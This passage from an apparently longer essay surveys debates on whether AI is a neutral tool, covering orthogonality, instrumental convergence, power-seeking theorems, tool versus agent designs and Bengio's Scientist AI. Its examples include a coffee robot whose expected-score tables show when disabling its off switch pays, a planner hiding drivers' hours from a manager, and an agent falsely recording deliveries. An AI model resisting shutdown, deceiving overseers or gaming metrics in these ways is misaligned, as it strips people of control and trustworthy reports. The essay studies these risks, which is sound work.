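In one respect, a general-purpose AI model is a better example of a neutral tool than a gun is. The same model can translate a poem, draft a contract or explain a chemical reaction, and its developers don't know which of these a given customer will want. Almost all of its abilities have some innocent justification, so it will rarely meet Miller's test for embodying a bad value. This also makes Andrew Ng's comparison with an electric motor attractive.

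But Miller offers his test only as a sufficient condition for embodying values, so a model that fails it may still embody them. Post-training often relies on people's ratings of answers, and raters need some standard of what makes one answer better than another. On Miller's definition, a basis for ranking is a value. A model that has learned to favour honest answers over flattering ones therefore has a value in its weights, even if it has no feelings about honesty.

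Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that AI agents can have values even on something close to Pitt's definition, which connects values with preferring a state of affairs and acting to bring it about. A bridge does neither, but an AI agent has a goal and makes decisions that advance it. Swoboda and Lauwaert mean agents with a component that ranks options by their moral quality, and they don't claim that such agents are conscious or have desires. They exclude simple cases like a cash machine, which displays a customer's true balance without any representation of honesty.

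As evidence, they cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) with 134 text-based adventure games. In these games, a player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The researchers labelled the scenes and choices for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and deception. They trained one agent by reinforcement learning to complete the games and collect achievements. One game has an achievement for eliminating a villain, which gives such an agent an incentive to shoot him.

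They then gave the agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgments of everyday situations. It gives each available action an immorality score, and the agent is less likely to choose actions with higher scores. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's illustration, returning a book to a shop's shelf scores −1 and stealing it scores +2. The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to play as a good and moral person. It did slightly worse on deception and better in the other twelve categories.

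The conscience is the better evidence against Pitt, because its ranking is in the weights of a trained model and anyone who asks to see the value can look at the score. Pitt could reply that the score is only a number, like the height of the bridge, and that the endorsement belongs to the people whose judgments went into the training data. That is partly right, but the conscience also scores actions those people never considered, and the result on deception suggests that its ranking was not quite what its builders wanted. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest this happened because the training data did not clearly label white lies as wrong.

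The GPT-4 result fits the tool view better. The weights were the same with and without the moral instructions. The difference came from a few sentences that somebody added, as an application developer might.

Swoboda and Lauwaert misleadingly call the agents without a moral component "value-free". The achievement-collecting agent was trained without morality, but it still ranks shooting the villain above sparing him if shooting earns more.

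If a system has to rank things, someone has to decide how. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of encoding values in artificial agents from the question of which values to encode. Because people disagree so much, he thinks the chosen values should treat them fairly and win wide support. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to Moses's bridges and extend the discussion to social media algorithms. The comparison fits in at least one way, because a feed has to rank posts, and most of its users had no more say in the order than bus passengers had in the height of the bridges.

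The location of the ranking matters for step 5. A rule about an application can address a ranking that comes from that application's instructions. But if the ranking is in the weights of a general-purpose model, a rule about hiring or medical diagnosis would address it only in that field. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that application developers can counteract some of it, but they would first have to know it was there.

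## 2008 to 2014: How an arbitrary goal could lead to harmful means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted step 1 of the tool view, that intelligence contains no values, but concluded from it that an intelligent machine could do harm. Without values, intelligence won't stop a machine from pursuing a worthless goal. They argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist interference.

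The idea that intelligence is separate from values is much older than AI. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man may believe that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep him dry, but he will take the umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. He can work out the means by reasoning, but his desire to stay dry has to come from somewhere else. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

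### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly separated intelligence from goals in machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other.

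Bostrom's main reason is that by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. If someone had reversed one sign in Samuel's checkers program, for example, the same search would have looked for ways to lose pieces. He also warned against expecting human motives in machines. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought such goals would be easier to build than human values.

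The thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom admitted a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

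*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the case for worrying about AI shows that hostile goals are possible and then treats them as likely. The objection is fair, because people train machines for particular tasks, and a machine trained to sort letters is more likely to end up with a goal related to letters than with a random one. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason to expect a machine's goal to be good, without giving any reason to expect it to be bad.

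### Would a very intelligent machine see that its goal was wrong?

The main objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise moral truths and act on them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, trace this idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings better understand what is moral and are more motivated to do it. They point out that people reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and a machine that thinks far better than people should be able to ask the same.

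The usual reply is that recognising a moral truth is different from caring about it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a superintelligent Go player that works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go. Häggström argues that moral knowledge would reliably restrain such a machine only if three disputed claims were true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them.

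Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even then, because a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

Moral truth might also be bad for people. If pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might turn everything, including human beings, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true but does not rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it.

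In any case, a defender of the tool view can't use this dissent, because its claim that enough intelligence brings values with it contradicts step 1.

### From a goal to its means

Samuel had conceded that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from the ones its programmer specified. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, that some of these would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, even when the original goal was harmless. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom preferred to call them instrumental goals, because people don't feel a drive to file their tax returns, yet most have reason to do so whatever else they want from life.

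The argument, which Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis, goes as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that it can achieve only over some period of time.
2. It chooses actions according to how much they improve its chances of achieving that goal.
3. For a wide range of goals, its chances are better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources.
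4. So agents with very different goals are likely to pursue these same means.

Keeping the same goal is perhaps the least obvious of these means. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone tries to alter so that it also values playing checkers. The robot resists because it would play less chess after the change. Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more basic than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided that the others have the same goal.

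Bostrom also argued that a machine with a modest goal might still use a large amount of resources. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the machine would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and no other action had a higher expected value.

He also listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goal to win the trust of others, and one that lacked the technology to gather resources easily might not try. These exceptions matter because step 4 follows from step 3 only if the benefits of the means outweigh their drawbacks.

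### The coffee calculation

In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. He argued that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, simply because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it is certain to deliver. It can disable the switch before it sets out, which lowers its score by 0.02. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, its score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so it disables the switch.

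Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| People use the switch only after the coffee arrives | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Disabling costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The objective subtracts a further 0.5 for disabling | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| The objective gives 1 for letting people switch it off | 1.00 | 0.98 |
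| People use the switch only when delivery would do harm, which scores −1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The second row shows that the machine has no wish to survive. Once the coffee has arrived, it gains nothing by staying on, so preventing someone from switching it off isn't worth even 0.02. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's later objection that AI never evolved a survival instinct therefore doesn't affect this calculation.

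Raising the penalty for disabling the switch works as long as the penalty is greater than the chance that someone will use the switch. If that chance rises to 20 per cent, leaving the switch alone scores 0.80, while disabling it with a penalty of 0.15 scores 0.85, so disabling it is again the better option. The incentive to disable the switch is therefore strongest when people are most likely to need it.

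Including obedience in the objective also works, but it takes some care. A penalty for disabling the switch does not cover locking the door to the room where the switch is. With the original figures, a reward for letting people switch the machine off has to be between 0.8 and 1. The machine still does better by disabling the switch if the reward is below 0.8, and if it is above 1, the machine does better by getting someone to switch it off than by bringing the coffee. The less the machine loses by disabling the switch, the closer to 1 the reward has to be.

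The last row is a simple version of Russell's own remedy, which Bruiger describes. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what people do. If someone reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the coffee is a bad idea, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch working. Bruiger objects that human behaviour is inconsistent and that Russell has not shown that machines built this way would be safe.

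In the original case, the goal is harmless and nobody told the machine to touch the switch. Whether a rule about how the machine is used could prevent the harm depends on who wrote the objective, as with Wiener's bottle factory.

### Does a goal bring a drive to optimise?

Bruiger thinks the argument is missing a step. He argues that a machine with a goal has no reason to stop people from interfering with that goal unless someone also gives it a "meta-goal" to optimise. He adds that a machine with no concept of its own existence will not try to preserve itself unless someone tells it to.

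He is right that having a goal is not the same as pursuing it to the utmost. The coffee machine disables the switch because it always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose instead that it accepts the first plan it finds that scores at least 0.85. Walking to the kitchen scores 0.90, so if the machine considers that plan first, it will accept it and leave the switch alone. If the threshold were 0.95, it would reject that plan, but disabling the switch would score high enough to be accepted.

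But the meta-goal is ordinary. Developers use reinforcement learning because they want a system to get higher scores, and Bruiger himself calls optimisation a goal of human designers. This means that nobody has to order the system separately to remove obstacles, though it doesn't guarantee that the trained system will compare plans as the coffee machine does.

The machine needs a model of the world in which the position of the switch affects whether the coffee arrives, and some action that can change that position. It does not need a concept of its own existence. Deep Blue had no such model or action, because it modelled only the chessboard. A robot that moves around a building and predicts the effects of its actions could have both. Researchers have since begun testing language models to see whether actual systems behave like this.

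### One kind of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon mainly object that the argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control requires general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

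Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. In the usual account, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. To do so, it has to think about the wider world as well as the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it couldn't.

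Häggström answers that there is no line, because the machine can consider any of these thoughts. But it needs a standard for deciding whether another goal would be better, and its only standard is its present goal. A machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, and keep the one it has. Häggström allows that it could change its goal in special cases. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

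This shows that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument, provided that the machine has a fixed final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström concedes that assuming such goals are possible makes part of his reply circular. People often don't seem to have such goals, and a trained model might not either. Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could cause "significant damage" if people design it or use it badly. They object to the argument for extinction risk, but step 4 of the tool view can be false even if humanity survives.

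### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, proved mathematical results about a related claim. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state s as:

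power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward from following the best policy from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, power is how much reward per step an agent could expect from the next step onwards, if we don't know what it will find rewarding.

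For example, suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Permanent shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. A room with two states, where the agent can stay in either or move between them, has more power because the agent can choose the state with the larger reward, which is 2/3 on average.

The theorems also concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which Turner and colleagues count by shuffling rewards between states. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward has to choose between shutdown and the room, and that the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and the room has it in the other four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six. With one shutdown state and 99 others to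 settle in, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99 per cent of cases. For the same reason, staying alive in the video game Pac-Man is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, with particular symmetries between the options. Real systems rarely act optimally and often observe only part of their surroundings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from anyone else.

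Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the method of counting is unreliable. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By this method, most agents should go there and stay, and developers would have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same. But then we can't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do, as the argument about shutdown did.

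This is a strong objection to basing a forecast on the theorems. It doesn't affect the coffee example, because the calculation there starts from a stated goal. No coffee arrives from Dreamland, so all ten states score 0 and the machine avoids them, just as it avoids shutdown.

Thorstad also questions whether shuffling rewards shows anything about an actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would produce many more criminal versions of him without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though they think this may be hard.

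### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help an agent, the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. He adds that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that pursuing these things would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent machine is assuming something about its desires.

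Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia is biased towards an option if, given n options, she is more likely than 1 in n to choose it. Gallow finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, if she only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

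Other philosophers reject even more of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support the conclusions about danger that people draw from the thesis.

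The best answer to Gallow is that developers don't choose goals at random. They want machines that fetch things, sell things and write programs, and a machine can rarely finish such a job if someone switches it off halfway through. So staying on may be useful for a much larger share of the goals people give machines than of all possible goals. But developers also train machines to behave well, so anyone who bases this answer on how developers really train machines has to count the good effects of that training too.

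*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore less useful for predicting the behavior of a coffee machine, which has no such chance.

Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing power from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Giving up 0.02 to disable a switch is likewise a long way from disempowering humanity. An argument that a machine would go that far has to show that each further step would also gain the machine more than it gives up, and that nothing else the machine values would outweigh that gain. Neither Bostrom's argument nor the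 theorems show this for machines in general.

Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to be so single-minded. Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cures for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to do so. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, which Bostrom and Häggström would expect of an intelligent machine. The test is weaker evidence of how a system would act during a long task when nobody is asking it about ethics.

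### Intelligence without a goal

All these arguments concern a system that already pursues a goal. Gallow asks why Sia couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything at all. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer his question either, because intelligence could be compatible with almost any goal without requiring one.

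The delivery firm's route program is a small example. As long as it only displays routes, it compares plans by cost but can't carry them out, and none of those plans involves preventing people from switching it off. If the firm lets it run the vans, scores it on completed deliveries and gives it access to the computer it runs on, the coffee calculation could begin to apply.

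## 2011 to 2019: The proposal to build tools instead of agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, began to question whether advanced AI had to be an agent. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a research charity. Its staff expected a machine far more intelligent than people to reshape the world to achieve whatever goal it had, and they wanted to learn how to give it a good one. Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a machine that works out what to do and leaves people to do it.

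### Compute, then display

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote out the difference as two short lists of instructions. A tool has these:

1. Calculate which action would give the highest value of some quantity P, using a fixed set of data.
2. Display the action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well.

An agent has these:

1. Make the same calculation.
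2. Carry out the action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the program to trick the driver, because its instructions are only to score routes and display the result, not to get the driver to follow it.

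He thought programmers could nearly always set the second step to "display", because in almost all existing software the code that works out an answer is separate from the code that acts on it. IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its best candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, a programmer could stop the machine after the scoring. Some objected that a machine would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could display a suggestion about what data to collect.

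Karnofsky did not think such a tool would be harmless. In an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, later published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he called a powerful one "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. So he accepted something like step 3 of the tool view, that the harm would come from people, but rejected step 4.

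Tallinn's main objection was that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a "master" program, a simple loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the loop queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky had earlier said that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, but he conceded that adding Tallinn's loop would "probably though not definitely" be trivial. If the code for acting is separate, as Karnofsky argued, people can easily add it.

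### What would the tool display?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but not that it would be simple to build safely. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that no program could check every possible plan. It took researchers about 30 years to find a program that solves a Rubik's Cube from any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that solved harder problems would have to search selectively, so its answers would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the goal someone gave it.

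He also thought the word "display" hid much of the difficulty. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Developers might therefore add a requirement that users understand the answer, or that its predictions come true.

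Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

Whether Karnofsky's tool could do this depends on what it scores. Suppose a delivery firm's program finds two plans. Plan X would save £100,000 a year but leave the drivers no time to rest, and plan Y would save £60,000. The manager would probably reject X if she knew about the drivers. The program could send her any of three messages:

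| Message | Saving if she accepts | Chance that she accepts | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with the drivers' hours | £100,000 | 0.1 | £10,000 |
| Y | £60,000 | 0.9 | £54,000 |
| X, without the drivers' hours | £100,000 | 0.9 | £90,000 |

A program that scores plans by what they would save if carried out ranks X first, but hiding the drivers' hours would not raise the score. A program that scores messages by their expected results sends the third message. The disease example requires this second kind of program, while Karnofsky's tool is meant to be the first.

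Karnofsky replied similarly in the comments, suggesting that the program print its answer by a fixed procedure that does not aim at any result. Yudkowsky said this was not unthinkable, but would at least be hard to achieve if the program could not reason about what its readers would understand.

A fixed procedure can still leave out what matters. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who also replied to Karnofsky, expected a superintelligent tool's plans to look like a list of errands, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. In *Tools versus agents*, he argued that people would depend almost entirely on summaries of these plans, so the rule for writing the summaries would matter as much as an agent's goal. If the delivery firm's summaries list only costs and delivery times, the manager won't learn about the drivers, even though nothing has deceived her. Armstrong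 concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed both tools and oracles (AIs that only answer questions). He warned that even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator immense power. He also argued that a tool could start to behave like an agent. Software that searches for solutions to hard problems may also plan how to run the search, and a good enough planner might find that the search would go better with more computers and with nobody able to interrupt it. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes these passages at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

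This is the instrumental convergence argument applied to a program that nobody designed as an agent. Bostrom acknowledges that the catastrophe comes only when the software carries out the plan. The program therefore needs some way to act, which it might have if it writes and runs its own code. Bostrom thought it could be better to build such a system openly as an agent, so that programmers could more easily see what would determine its behaviour.

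### Why tools might lose to agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not choose them. Gwern argues that agents will be more profitable, because requiring a person to approve each action slows a system down.

Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the program and five for a person to approve the result. If engineers make the program ten times faster, the decision takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 minutes, so the whole process is only about 1.8 times as fast. If the program took no time at all, the approval would still take five minutes, and the process would be exactly twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If approval takes a share h of the original time, and engineers make the rest s times faster, then:

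overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/h. The firm can go further only by shortening the approval or removing it, and it gains more by removing it as the program improves:

| Program's time | Total with approval | Total without approval | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 11 times as fast |
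| 3 seconds | 5.05 minutes | 3 seconds | 101 times as fast |

The speed that worried Wiener in 1960 also gives firms a reason to stop supervising their machines. In Gwern's example, a high-frequency trading firm that waited for people to approve each trade could not compete. People may also make the results worse. Gwern reports that by about 2007, in chess contests between teams made up of people and computers, the people's mistakes increasingly decided games, even clicks on the wrong square. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without anyone's approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix.

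The argument from speed is much weaker where approval takes up a small part of the process. If a drug trial takes two years and a committee needs one week to approve it, removing the committee makes the process only about 1 per cent faster. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may also slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure to build agents to remain.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system to learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils, to within a tenth of a degree. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand tests. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it will need ten, because halving 100 degrees ten times leaves less than a tenth of a degree. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo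 reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that people had never recorded.

These are real advantages, but Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of a picture to process. A program can make such choices, or pick the next temperature to test, without any goal in the outside world that would give it a reason to disable an off switch. So his evidence shows that systems work better when they choose what to compute and what to study, which is a weaker claim than that the best systems will act freely in the world.

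Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Even Google Maps changes traffic when thousands of drivers follow its routes, and then collects data on the result. He suspects that Google constantly tests versions of Maps to increase use, which would make it something like an agent whose goal is more visits to its website.

Gwern's example of YouTube is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's proposal. YouTube's recommender used to predict the next video, but engineers replaced it with a system that used reinforcement learning to account for later effects on viewers. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher on that work said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". By Karnofsky's lists the system is a tool, because it only displays suggestions, but it also scores those suggestions by their results.

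### Testing the "superset" proof

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only communicate. It can therefore always match the tool, and do better whenever acting helps.

The mathematics is correct, since adding options to a set can't lower its highest score. But the proof concerns the best possible agent, which developers may not be able to build. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. He also acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think the best tools and agents are equally intelligent.

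The proof also measures quality by a score that may leave something out. Suppose displaying the best route scores 5 and is worth 5 to the firm. An agent can also record parcels as delivered while they are still in the van, which scores 8 but costs the firm 20. The agent's best score is higher than the tool's, but the firm ends up 25 worse off than with the tool. The proof therefore gives people a reason to expect agents to outscore tools on whatever measure buyers use, but not a reason to want that outcome.

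### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed that economic pressure would favour one general agent. Gwern summarises Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically, despite the benefits of agency. Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, and neither would need a long-term goal.

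Bostrom had objected that nobody could write special software for every job in a modern economy, because there are too many jobs and they keep changing. Drexler answered that developing new services would itself be a service. People could automate AI research and quickly improve the whole collection of services without creating a single agent that improves itself. He did not deny that people could also build agents, but thought a world with very capable services would be better prepared to deal with them.

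His proposal depends on how people connect the services. Suppose a delivery firm buys one service that forecasts traffic, one that plans routes and one that sends instructions to vans. Each finishes its task and stops. If the firm feeds the results of each round into the next, and adjusts the services to complete more deliveries, the combined system is an agent, even though none of the individual services is one.

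### Who predicted better?

Karnofsky announced in September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that he had changed his mind about the tool proposal, and he gave fuller reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Because of reinforcement learning, he had come to think that an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also expected a tool to show how it reached its answers, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard to see. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

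In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, users of the forum LessWrong discussed *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing systems that generate text for people to use, but thought Gwern was winning the argument, because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense. An earlier story by a researcher at the Institute had described a machine that was told to fill a cauldron and could not be trusted to stop at a sensible point. ChatGPT's common sense is evidence against expecting AI to take every instruction literally, but it doesn't favour tools over agents.

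Those comments came before language models placed in a loop worked well as agents. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. Gwern was therefore right about what people would build. Karnofsky could still be right that tools would be safer, and Bengio and colleagues returned to a version of his proposal partly because of the risks of agents.

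### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI without goals. The design, which Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They propose using it to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to block an agent's proposed action when it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

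The design takes account of several theories instead of relying on the most likely one:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent proposes to send a lorry over an old bridge. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.7, the chance of a collapse is 0.01. Under another, which has a probability of 0.3, it is 0.2. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067. If the firm's limit is 0.05, the guardrail blocks the journey, though a system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it.

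LawZero starts from the principle that understanding can exist apart from any preference about what happens in the world. This is close to step 1 of the tool view, but LawZero treats it as something that developers have to achieve through training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), its researchers warn that training AI for its effects can produce goals that designers never specified. They propose two main precautions for the part that makes the predictions, which they call the Predictor:

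- Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses a prediction. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, it can forecast how an action would change the world, but doesn't score higher if the change happens.
- The training data separate facts from what people have said. A politician's promise to cut taxes, for example, would count as evidence that he made the promise, without implying that he will keep it or that cutting taxes is a good goal.

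Bengio and colleagues published their research plan for the design in February 2025, and LawZero announced the formal safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* on 2 July 2026. The argument concerns a Predictor trained to approximate the correct probabilities, so how far it applies to a real network depends on how closely the network approximates them.

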